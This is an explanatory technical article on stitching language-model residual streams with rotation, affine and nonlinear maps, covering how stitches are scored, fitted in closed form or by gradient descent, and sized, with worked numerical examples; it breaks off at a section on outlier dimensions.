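# Rotation, affine and nonlinear maps for stitching the residual streams of language models

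## What is stitching, and how is a stitch scored?

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by joining them. The early layers of one network process an input, a small fitted map converts their output, and the late layers of the other network turn the converted output into a prediction. If the joined network predicts about as well as the originals, the map has preserved the information the late layers need. If a very simple map is enough, that is evidence that the two networks represent their input in similar ways. Researchers first stitched image classifiers. In language models, the map converts a vector called the residual stream.

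### The residual stream and the next-token loss

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer applies a linear projection to the stream, computes on the result, and adds its output back through another linear projection. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

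The later layers get all their input from the stream, so the boundary between two layers is a natural place to cut a model. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the vectors, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to them to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So even two models that carry out exactly the same computation could hold vectors that look unrelated entry by entry, and joining them would need a map.

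A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its next-token loss measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of predicted tokens and $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural, and a lower loss is better. Many papers report perplexity, $e^{L}$, instead. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, and an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10%. With base-2 logarithms, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, the loss is in bits per token and perplexity is $2^{L}$, which gives the same number.

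Losses from different papers are rarely directly comparable, because they depend on the evaluation procedure and the tokenizer. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 (a loss of 2.97 nats) on the WikiText-2 test set when the text is split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The perplexity falls to 16.44 (2.80 nats) when successive blocks overlap by half, because the model then sees more context before most predictions. This 0.17-nat difference comes from the evaluation procedure alone, and it could easily hide a real difference between two stitches.

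### The stitched model

Call the source model $f$ and the receiver model $g$, as Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, do. Let $f_{\le \ell}$ be the source's layers up to layer $\ell$, let $g_{>m}$ be the receiver's layers after layer $m$, and let $T$ be the stitch. The stitched model is the composition

$$F = g_{>m} \circ T \circ f_{\le \ell}$$

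which runs from right to left: source layers, then map, then receiver layers. Both original models stay frozen, and only the parameters of $T$ change during fitting. In a transformer, $T$ acts on each token's vector separately and with the same weights, so it cannot move information from one token to another. The method assumes that both models read the same tokens, so that each vector in one model has a counterpart in the other.

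Stitched models can differ in width and depth. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined layer 6 of GPT-2 Small to layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium, the Medium layer whose activations correlated best with those of Small's layer 6.

Stitching comes from computer vision. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested whether two convolutional image classifiers with different weights captured the same visual information. They kept the upper layers of the classifier AlexNet and replaced its lower layers with those of other networks, adding a linear "stitching layer" in between. Without a fitted stitching layer, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of images. With one, a cut after the first convolutional layer gave a 43% error rate, the same as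 unmodified AlexNet. Later cuts gave higher error rates. After the fifth convolutional layer, the error was 50% if the lower layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, AlexNet's own training set, and 65% if they came from one trained on photographs of places.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a general test of whether successful networks learn the same internal representations. They define the stitching penalty as the loss of the best stitched model minus the receiver's loss. A penalty near zero means that the source's early layers can replace the receiver's.

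They mainly worried that a powerful enough stitch could learn to turn any representation into any other, and a low penalty would then be no evidence about the source. They therefore kept the stitch linear, so that it would translate between the two networks without doing any of the computing. For transformers, they applied the same linear function to every token. As a check, they stitched an untrained, randomly initialised network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. Full fine-tuning of the receiver's upper layers failed the equivalent check, because the results did not always distinguish a trained source from a random one.

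Stitching also depends on direction, so a stitch from one network into another may work well even when the reverse stitch works badly. Similarity indices such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in two networks, give the same score in either order.

### Three kinds of map, in order of freedom

Bansal and colleagues note that choosing a family of stitches means choosing which differences between two models to ignore. For example, if the stitch may be any orthogonal matrix, rotating the source's vectors does not change the penalty. Rotations, affine maps and nonlinear networks therefore test for different kinds of similarity between the same two models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes what the linear kinds of map preserve.

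A rotation (strictly an orthogonal matrix, so reflections count too) preserves all distances and angles between vectors. Fitting one tests whether the two models arrange their inputs in the same shape and differ only in its orientation.

An affine map multiplies by any matrix and adds a constant shift. It can stretch some directions, shrink others and drop some altogether, so in general it preserves neither distances nor angles. Stitching with an affine map instead of a rotation tests whether the source contains what the receiver needs in linear form, even if features have different sizes or sit at different angles to one another in the two models.

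A nonlinear stitch can bend the space as well. It may be an MLP, with a hidden layer between input and output, or an autoencoder that passes both models' vectors through one shared hidden space. If a nonlinear stitch clearly beats the best affine map, the source's vector contains information that the receiver can use but no affine map can extract.

Every rotation is also an affine map, and an MLP with a wide enough hidden layer can closely approximate any affine map. With perfect fitting, more flexible maps therefore can't have a higher fitting loss. They can still do worse on other measures or on data outside the fitting set.

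### Direct matching and task-loss matching

There are two main choices for the quantity to minimise, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, gave them their names. Direct matching makes the stitch's output resemble the receiver's own vector at the cut:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(f_{\le \ell}(x)) - g_{\le m}(x) \rVert^2$$

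The receiver's later layers play no part in the fitting. Task-loss matching runs the whole stitched model, measures its prediction error, and sends gradients back through the frozen receiver layers to adjust $T$. For a language model this is

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_F(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where $p_F$ is the stitched model's probability for the true next token. A variant trains the stitched model to copy the receiver's output probabilities. Csiszárik and colleagues used that variant in their image experiments and found that fitting to the true labels gave closely correlated results.

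The two targets can lead to very different stitches. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, Csiszárik and colleagues got nearly the receiver's full accuracy with task-loss matching, while direct matching broke the network at several layers. Lenc and Vedaldi had earlier found something similar when they fitted linear maps to undo a vertical flip of the input image. From the third convolutional layer upwards, maps fitted to the classification loss classified better, but maps fitted to reconstruct the features had smaller reconstruction error.

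The likely reason is that squared error weights each direction by how much the vectors vary along it, whereas the receiver's later layers may depend heavily on a low-variance direction and barely use a high-variance one. Small errors at the cut can also grow through the later layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in large vision models, direct matching left very small distances at the cut and much larger ones at the final layer, especially for early cuts.

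Task-loss matching can be hard to train from a random start. With a cut at layer 2, Mai and colleagues trained a randomly initialised stitch on the task loss and reached only 25.1% accuracy on an image-classification benchmark. The gradient had to pass back through about twenty frozen layers to reach the stitch, the only part being trained. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the stitch on a third target, matching the receiver's final-layer features, and then on the task loss. Task-loss matching can also reach a good loss by feeding the receiver vectors unlike any it produces itself, as Balogh and Jelasity argue.

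For language models, Chen and colleagues chose direct matching because task-loss matching would have meant backpropagating through the back halves of both models. They fitted one affine map in each direction and added a penalty that pushed each map towards the inverse of the other. Their losses therefore show what one particular affine map achieves, and an affine map fitted to the task loss might well do better. A fair comparison between an affine and a nonlinear stitch uses the same target for both.

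### The scores

Whatever target an experimenter uses for fitting, the finished stitch still needs a score, and the literature uses several.

| Score | Definition | Perfect value | Receiver's later layers run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Mean squared distance between the stitch's output and the receiver's own vector | 0 | No |
| Explained variance | 1 minus the squared error, divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean vector | 1 | No |
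| Retrieval accuracy | Share of inputs whose converted vector is nearer to its true counterpart than to any other candidate | 1 | No |
| Steering agreement | Effect of a transferred steering vector, relative to the effect of the receiver's own | 1 | Yes |
| Next-token loss | Cross-entropy of the stitched model on held-out text | None; needs a reference | Yes |

The last column follows Klabunde and colleagues' distinction between representational similarity, which concerns internal vectors, and functional similarity, which concerns outputs. They stress that neither kind of similarity guarantees the other.

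Reconstruction error depends on how long the receiver's vectors are, so the same error can be good in one model and poor in another. Explained variance corrects for this. It is zero for a map that does only as well as guessing the average vector, and negative for a map that does worse. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus this value.

Explained variance can be measured on a map's output directly or on the output of another network that runs after the map. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a residual vector as a sum of a few learned feature directions, on one copy of a small language model, Pythia-70m. He then ran it on another copy that differed only in its random starting point, and explained variance was negative. After he applied a single rotation to the second copy's vectors,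 it rose to within 0.025 of what the SAE achieves on its own model. These figures measure the rotation and the SAE together, and scoring the rotation's output directly could give a different number.

Retrieval accuracy, or precision at 1, measures how often a search with the mapped vector returns the correct match first. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) used it for language models that had each learned a single language. These models share no tokens, so the paper paired translated sentences and represented each sentence by one pooled vector. The score depends on the size of the candidate pool. The same rotations found the right translation 88.7% of the time among test sentences, and 77.5% of the time when the pool also included the sentences used for fitting. The search uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the vectors.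 A map can therefore have larger reconstruction error and better retrieval accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues found when they compared rotations with affine maps.

Steering agreement tests whether a direction has the same effect after conversion. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make a model answer in a given language by subtracting its average activation on English text from its average on text in that language. They passed each vector through the stitch's matrix, leaving out the constant shift because a steering vector is a direction, not a position. Then they counted how many of the receiver's answers were in the intended language, divided by the count for the receiver's own steering vector, and clipped the ratio to between 0 and 1. For two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, the ratios clustered near 0 and 1, so an average over languages would describe few of them. McCann sorts transferred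 vectors into clean, partial and inverted, where an inverted vector pushes the output the opposite way. Clipping the ratio at 0 hides the difference between an inverted vector and one that has no effect.

In a related test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the receiver's residual vector at one word with a converted vector for a different word, such as the name of another country. They then counted how often this made the matching answer, such as that country's capital, more probable. Random vectors score about 50%, so 50% is the baseline.

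Next-token loss is the only one of these scores that covers everything the receiver does with ordinary text. It is also the only one without a fixed perfect score.

### The gap closed

To say how much a nonlinear stitch improves on an affine one, it helps to express the improvement as a share of what was left to gain:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{L_{\text{affine}} - L_{\text{nonlinear}}}{L_{\text{affine}} - L_{\text{reference}}}$$

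A value of 0 means that the nonlinear stitch does as well as the affine one, 1 means that it reaches the reference loss, and a negative value means that it does worse than the affine one.

The reference loss is hard to choose. The receiver's own loss is a natural choice and matches the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues, since the experiment replaces the receiver's early layers and measures how much performance drops. But the receiver's late layers have only what the source's early layers extracted from the text, so if the source is the weaker model, the source's loss may be the more realistic target.

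For the GPT-2 pair in Chen and colleagues, the share of the gap that a stitch closes depends heavily on which model is the baseline. On a corpus of web text, the source, GPT-2 Small, has a loss of 3.07 nats; the receiver, GPT-2 Medium, has 2.77; and the affine stitch between them has 3.08. A hypothetical MLP stitch with a loss of 3.07 would close 100% of the gap between the affine stitch and the source, but about 3% of the gap between the affine stitch and the receiver. The first figure is also fragile, because the gap to the source is only 0.01 nats and rounding in the reported losses could double it or reduce it to zero.

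Neither the receiver's loss nor the source's loss is a strict lower bound on the stitched model's loss. Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures into one trained on 10,000, and the stitched model had a lower error than the receiver. A stitched model can also beat the source, because a strong receiver may use the source's vectors better than the source's own late layers do. For some cuts, Mai and colleagues' stitched models outperformed both of the models they were made from.

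Part of such a gain could come from the stitch itself, which is a new module trained on the task. Mai and colleagues controlled for this with a self-stitch, which places the same module inside a single model at the same depth and trains it in the same way. Their stitched models beat the self-stitched ones too. They measured accuracy on image tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how often a stitched language model would beat its parts, but the same control can be used for language models. A stitch trained on next-token loss on one kind of text can adapt to that text, and a self-stitched receiver is a baseline with the same advantage.

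The gap closed can therefore exceed 1 even when nothing is wrong. But if the affine stitch already beats the reference, the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless, so only the losses are worth comparing.

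## How are the three kinds of map fitted?

To fit any of the three kinds of map, an experimenter runs both models on the same text and records, for each token, the residual vectors at the source's cut and at the receiver's. Here $x_i$ is the source's vector at token $i$ (no longer the token itself), $y_i$ is the receiver's, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two widths. Direct matching regresses the $y_i$ on the $x_i$. For rotations and affine maps, the best fit has an exact formula that needs only the means and covariances of the recorded vectors. Nonlinear stitches need gradient descent, as does any stitch fitted to the next-token loss.

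In a two-dimensional example, the source has four vectors, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The receiver's vector for a source vector $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(-2x_2,\, x_1)$, which is the source vector rotated by 90 degrees and then stretched by a factor of 2 along the first axis. The four target vectors are therefore $(0,1)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(2,0)$. Their mean is zero and their squared lengths add up to $1+4+1+4=10$, so a map with a total squared error of $E$ explains $1-E/10$ of the variance.

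### The rotation

The rotation fit looks for an orthogonal matrix $R$ and a shift $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (R x_i + b) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I.$$

For any fixed $R$, the best shift $b$ is $\bar y - R\bar x$, so the stitch maps the average source vector exactly to the average receiver vector. Substituting this $b$ leaves the same problem without a shift, for the centred vectors $\tilde x_i = x_i - \bar x$ and $\tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y$. The finished stitch is $R(x-\bar x)+\bar y$.

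Centring matters because a model's hidden vectors often sit in a narrow cone around their mean. In *Rotate2Think*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026) fitted a rotation within a single model, from its average final-layer vector over a prompt to its average vector over the reasoning that follows. The vectors in each set had an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 to their own mean, while the two means had a similarity of about 0.66 to each other. Without centring, a rotation would mostly align the two means, which a shift could do instead. The rotation formula in Zhou and colleagues has no shift but their affine map does, so the difference in reconstruction error between the two combines the effects of shifting and stretching.

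Expanding the square for the centred vectors gives

$$\sum_i \lVert \tilde y_i - R\tilde x_i \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \tilde y_i \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i \tilde y_i^\top R\, \tilde x_i .$$

A rotation preserves lengths, so the first two sums do not depend on $R$, and the best rotation maximizes the last sum. That sum equals $\operatorname{tr}(R^\top M)$, where $M = \sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i^\top$ is the cross-covariance matrix (up to a factor of $n$). Each entry of $M$ measures how one receiver coordinate varies with one source coordinate.

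The singular value decomposition writes $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the singular values. It pairs up directions: column $v_k$ of $V$ is a direction in the source, column $u_k$ of $U$ is its partner in the receiver, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength with which the two vary together. Putting the decomposition into the trace gives

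$$\operatorname{tr}(R^\top U \Sigma V^\top) = \sum_k \sigma_k Q_{kk}, \qquad Q = V^\top R^\top U .$$

$Q$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed $\sum_k \sigma_k$, and it reaches that value when $Q$ is the identity, which means

$$R = UV^\top .$$

The best rotation maps each source direction $v_k$ to the corresponding direction $u_k$. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2015), a tutorial that uses this method to align sets of points, credits the solution to Schönemann's PhD thesis.

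*LDLE* (2021), a paper on dimensionality reduction, points out that the best-fitting rotation is unique only if $M$ has full rank. After centring, $n$ tokens give $M$ a rank of at most $n-1$, so a model of width $d$ needs at least $d+1$ tokens. With fewer, the data don't determine where some source directions should map, so many rotations fit equally well and the software returns an arbitrary one.

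An optional scale factor $s$ lets the stitch enlarge or shrink everything by the same amount, which still preserves angles. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) derives the shift, scale and rotation together and finds that the best rotation does not depend on the scale. One can therefore fit $R$ as before and then set

$$s = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k}{\sum_i \lVert \tilde x_i \rVert^2}.$$

A rotation between some models must include the scale. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how much hidden states vary within groups of similarly labelled texts. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. Centred vectors are therefore several hundred times as long in the second model as in the first, and an unscaled rotation between the two would have a very large reconstruction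 error even if the two sets of vectors had exactly the same shape.

In the four-point example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

its singular values are 4 and 2, and $UV^\top$ is the quarter turn that sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-x_2,x_1)$. The first and third points land on their targets. The second lands on $(-1,0)$ instead of $(-2,0)$ and the fourth on $(1,0)$ instead of $(2,0)$, so the squared error is $1+1=2$ and the rotation explains 80% of the variance. The expansion above gives the same error: $10+4-2\times 6=2$. The best scale is $s=6/4=1.5$. Every point then misses by 0.5, the squared error is $4\times 0.25=1$, and the scaled rotation explains 90%. The scale of 1.5 is a compromise between one axis that needs a factor of 1 and another that needs a factor of 2.

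### Rotations between models of different width

When the widths differ, $M$ is rectangular, and so is $UV^\top$ if the decomposition keeps only paired directions. The result is a partial isometry, which preserves lengths and angles inside one subspace of the source and sends everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used such maps between models of many widths, fitting them to J-lens vectors instead of recorded residual vectors. A word's J-lens vector is the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

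A map from a narrow model to a wider one keeps everything in the source. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and GPT-2 Medium 1,024, so a rotation from Small to Medium places Small's vectors, undistorted, in a 768-dimensional slice of Medium's space. Along the other 256 directions, the mapped vectors match the average $\bar y$ for every token. The derivation still holds because a matrix with orthonormal columns also preserves lengths, and *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Variable Projection* (2018) gives the same closed form for this case.

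In the other direction, the map must discard 256 of Medium's dimensions. The length of $R\tilde x_i$ then depends on which subspace the map keeps, so the second sum in the expansion is no longer constant. $UV^\top$ still maximises the trace, but it need not minimise the squared error, and the minimiser has no general closed form. Comparing reconstruction errors in the two directions therefore means comparing an optimal map with one that may not be optimal.

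The amount of fitting data can limit a map's rank, as can the models' widths. Murphy and Brostow's maps have rank at most $\min(d_A, d_B, n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of fitting vectors. For some transfers between language models and image classifiers, they had only 582 class names to fit on, so the map could match at most 581 directions. The map then sends to zero any direction the data doesn't constrain, which is easier to interpret than rotating it arbitrarily.

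### The affine map

The affine fit drops the orthogonality constraint:

$$\min_{W,b} \sum_i \lVert y_i - (W x_i + b) \rVert^2 .$$

Centring removes $b$ as before. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W S = M$, so $W = M S^{-1}$, where $S=\sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top$ holds the source's variances and covariances. Both fits start from the cross-covariance $M$. The rotation discards its singular values, while the affine map keeps them and corrects for how much the source varies in each direction.

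That correction is a weak point. If the source barely varies along some direction, $S^{-1}$ multiplies by a huge number there, and the map amplifies noise. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$ on the size of the matrix, which changes the solution to

$$W = M(S+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each principal direction of the source activations by $e/(e+\lambda)$, where $e$ is the sum of the squared activations along that direction. Coefficients hardly change when $e$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and shrink towards zero when it is much smaller.

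Given the variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured, a penalty that is negligible in Gemma could shrink the map almost to zero in LLaMA. Experimenters therefore tie $\lambda$ to the scale of the data or tune it. Murphy and Brostow set it to a multiple of the source's average squared length and chose the multiple by cross-validation. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 10,000 on held-out sentences. As $\lambda$ grows large, $W$ approaches $M/\lambda$, which has the same singular vectors as the rotation but unequal singular values, so it still favours the directions that vary most strongly together.

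The affine map has the same rank limit as the partial isometry. $W$ has $d_B$ rows and $d_A$ columns, so a stitch from a narrow model into a wide one can write to at most $d_A$ directions of the receiver. Chen and colleagues ran into this limit when they transferred whole sparse autoencoders from a small model to a larger one. The transferred autoencoder could read from and write to only a subspace as wide as the small model. They suggest this partly explains its poor reconstruction.

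A non-square matrix also has no inverse, so stitching in both directions takes two maps. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each by its own ridge regression. Chen and colleagues trained an upward map $T_\uparrow$ and a downward map $T_\downarrow$ together, on the sum over tokens of

$$\lVert T_\uparrow x - y\rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow y - x\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow x - x\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow y - y\rVert^2 .$$

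The third term can reach zero if the first model is the narrower one. The fourth generally cannot, because a vector loses some of its components when it passes through the narrower space. They used $\alpha=1$ after comparing next-token losses at different strengths. The two extra terms pull each map away from the least-squares optimum for its own direction, so the stitch has a higher reconstruction error than the best affine map.

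Fitting an affine map to the next-token loss has no closed-form solution. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) instead trained a linear layer between pairs of models, such as Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, to minimise the cross-entropy of the joined model's predictions. For pairs with different tokenizers, the correct answer at each position was the first token that the receiver's tokenizer would produce from the remaining text. The least-squares map is a natural starting point for such training because it already produces vectors close to the receiver's own.

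In the example, $S = 2I$, so $W = M/2$, which sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(-2x_2, x_1)$. All four points land on their targets, and the affine map explains 100% of the variance. A ridge penalty of $\lambda=2$ would multiply $W$ by $2/(2+2)=\tfrac12$. Each output would be half its target, and the squared error would be $10/4=2.5$. The affine map would then explain only 75% of the variance, less than the plain rotation, so a badly chosen penalty can change which kind of map explains more.

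### Whiten, rotate, recolour

Two models may agree about which directions correspond and disagree only about how much each one varies. A map for that case has three steps:

1. Whiten both models' vectors, so that within each model every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
2. Fit a rotation $R$ between the two sets of whitened vectors with the formula above.
3. Recolour the result, which means giving it the receiver's own variances and correlations.

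With $C_A$ and $C_B$ for the two models' covariance matrices, the whole map is

$$W = C_B^{1/2}\, R\, C_A^{-1/2}.$$

Whitening amplifies noise in low-variance directions, just as least squares does, so Murphy and Brostow mix each covariance matrix with a uniform one:

$$C = (1-\eta)\,S' + \eta\,\bar\sigma^2 I .$$

Here $S'$ is the model's measured covariance matrix and $\bar\sigma^2$ is its average variance per dimension. At $\eta=1$, whitening only rescales, so the method returns the plain rotation with an overall scale. Smaller values of $\eta$ correct more of the difference in variances. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) describes a variant that whitens only the source. The same derivation applies because rotation also preserves the total length of whitened vectors.

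Only the second step uses paired vectors. Each covariance matrix comes from one model alone, so the stretching part cannot fit quirks of the particular pair of models.

When the widths are equal and there is no shrinkage or penalty, the least-squares and whiten-rotate-recolour maps differ in only one factor. Let $UPV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance of the whitened vectors. The diagonal entries of $P$ are the canonical correlations, which lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well each source direction predicts its partner. The least-squares map is $C_B^{1/2}UPV^\top C_A^{-1/2}$, and whiten-rotate-recolour replaces $P$ with the identity. Least squares therefore shrinks poorly predicted directions, while whiten-rotate-recolour does not. Whiten-rotate-recolour has the larger squared error, but its outputs vary as much as the receiver's own vectors.

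If the receiver's vectors are an exact invertible linear function of the source's, every canonical correlation is 1 and the two maps coincide. This happens in the four-point example, where whiten-rotate-recolour also explains 100%. In general, the combined map is not a rotation and can change angles between vectors.

### Nonlinear stitches

Suppose the receiver's first coordinate also contains $|x_1|$, so the target becomes $(-2x_2+|x_1|,\ x_1)$. The four targets are now $(1,1)$, $(-2,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(2,0)$, with mean $(0.5,\,0)$. After centring, their squared lengths sum to $1.25+6.25+1.25+2.25=11$.

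The new term takes the values 1, 0, 1, 0 on the four points, and it has no linear correlation with $x_1$ or $x_2$. The best matrix $W$ is therefore the same as before, and the shift supplies the term's average, 0.5. Each point misses by 0.5 in the first coordinate, the squared error is $4\times 0.25=1$, and the affine map explains $10/11$, or 91%. No choice of matrix can do better. Two ReLU units, which compute $\max(t,0)$, supply the missing term exactly:

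$$|x_1| = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x_1).$$

The same cross-covariance gives the other linear fits. The plain rotation has a squared error of $11+4-12=3$, and the scaled rotation has $11-9=2$. Whiten-rotate-recolour stretches the first output by 2.12 instead of 2 and has an error of 1.03.

| Map | Variance explained, original target | Variance explained, with the absolute-value term |
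|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 80% | 73% |
| Rotation with one scale | 90% | 82% |
| Whiten-rotate-recolour | 100% | 90.6% |
| Affine | 100% | 90.9% |
| Small ReLU network | 100% | 100% |

The simplest nonlinear stitch for a language model is a one-hidden-layer network. Zhou and colleagues used

$$T(x) = W_2\operatorname{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)+b_2$$

with as many hidden units as the model has dimensions, and minimised the squared distance to the receiver's vector. They trained it with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, for up to 200 passes over the data, and stopped early when the error on a held-out tenth of the training set had not improved for 20 passes.

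A drawback of this design is that the linear part of the map must also pass through the ReLU units. In the example, passing $x_2$ through also takes units, for instance $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-x_2)$, which brings the total to four. If the data has a limited range, a large bias can keep a unit always active, so that it behaves linearly. A network with $d$ hidden units can therefore copy any affine map of width $d$, but copying one of full rank uses every unit and leaves none to model nonlinearity. An MLP of this size has to give up some linear accuracy to model curvature, so its failure to beat the affine map would not prove that there is no nonlinear structure.

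A second design avoids the trade by giving the linear part its own path. Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeKV*, used

$$T(z) = P\bar z + b + \alpha\, D\,\sigma(U\bar z), \qquad \bar z = \operatorname{LayerNorm}(z),$$

where $P$ is a matrix, $\sigma$ is GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and $U$ and $D$ here are the input and output matrices of a nonlinear branch. The learned number $\alpha$ works as a gate. It starts at 0.001, so the stitch begins as a nearly linear map, and training opens the branch only if that lowers the loss. Their stitch converts a larger model's key-value cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, into a smaller model's format, and they did not apply it to the residual stream. The same form would fit there.

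Behnam and colleagues set $P$ and $b$ by ridge regression on up to 256 positions from each of 512 texts before starting gradient descent. Their objective combines both targets by adding an alignment loss (made of squared error and cosine distance to the receiver's own cache) to 0.1 times the divergence between the source's next-token predictions and the stitched model's. They copied the source's predictions because their source was the stronger model. Without the LayerNorm, setting $\alpha$ to zero would give exactly the affine map, so any reduction in the same loss would come from the branch. But LayerNorm is itself nonlinear, because it rescales every input vector to a standard length, so some of the reduction could come from it instead.

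An autoencoder stitch fits neither map directly. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent language model, to the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Each model has an encoder $E$ into a shared hidden space and a decoder $D$ out of it. With $z_A = \operatorname{LN}(E_A(x_A))$ and $z_B = \operatorname{LN}(E_B(x_B))$, where $\operatorname{LN}$ is a LayerNorm without trainable parameters, training minimises

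$$\lVert D_A(z_A+\xi_A)-x_A\rVert^2+\lVert D_B(z_B+\xi_B)-x_B\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z_A-z_B\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms make each model's vector recoverable from its own hidden code. The third, with $\lambda=1$, pulls the two codes for the same token together. Stitching uses the source's encoder and the receiver's decoder, giving $D_B(z_A)$. No term compares that output with the receiver's vector, so the stitch works only to the extent that the two codes match. Adding such a term would turn the method into direct matching.

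The noise $\xi$, with a standard deviation of 0.4, discourages a degenerate solution in which both encoders give nearly the same code for every token. Such codes would also make the third term small, but the noise would cover the little variation they have and make them hard to decode, which would raise the first two terms.

### Parameters and data at a width of 4,096

The table counts the parameters that one stitch would need between two models of width 4,096, the width of both of Kotama and colleagues' models. A square matrix of that width has $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, entries. The branch in the gated design has a hidden layer four times as wide as the models, as in Behnam and colleagues' design.

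| Stitch | Size in terms of width $d$ | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $d(d-1)/2$ free values, plus the shift | 8.4 million |
| Affine | $d^2+d$ | 16.8 million |
| One-hidden-layer ReLU network | $2d^2+2d$ | 33.6 million |
| Linear map with gated branch | about $9d^2$ | 151 million |
| Autoencoder, all four networks | about $16d^2$ | 268.5 million |

The autoencoder's parameter total covers 64 cases, because Kotama and colleagues trained a single autoencoder for all 32 layers and both directions. Only the means and standard deviations differ between layers. Separate affine maps for the same cases would take about 1.07 billion parameters.

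An affine map of this width has 4,097 unknowns for each output coordinate. With that many tokens or fewer, least squares generally fits its training data perfectly, even if the pairs are shuffled. This overfitting shrinks slowly as tokens are added. On 22,400 tokens, a map fitted to unrelated vectors would still explain about 18% of the variance of its training data. Kotama and colleagues warn that one of their linear comparisons, which used 22,400 tokens for both fitting and scoring, overstates the fit for this reason. For the affine stitches inside the joined models, they used 40,096 tokens, about ten per unknown.

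A rotation has about half as many free values as an affine map, and it cannot magnify noise because it preserves lengths. It works better on small samples, although it is not unique with fewer than $d+1$ tokens. Zhou and colleagues used roughly 4,000 training sentences per language pair, each reduced to a single vector, which would be too few to fit an unpenalised affine map of width 4,096.

Nonlinear stitches usually need more data. Kotama and colleagues trained theirs on 7.44 million pairs of residual vectors and went through them about 228 times. Each token position supplies a pair at every layer, so the pairs came from only about 232,000 positions, and those from neighbouring layers are similar. Chen and colleagues fitted their affine maps by gradient descent on 200 million tokens, far more than a closed-form fit requires. Even so, with the activations already stored, the fit took less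 than 2% of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70m.

### Outlier dimensions

Residual streams often have a few coordinates with far greater variance than the rest. Murphy and Brostow counted a coordinate as an outlier if its variance was more than ten times the median and it dominated one of the main directions of variation. They found such coordinates in the late-layer residual vectors of 7 of 17 language models.

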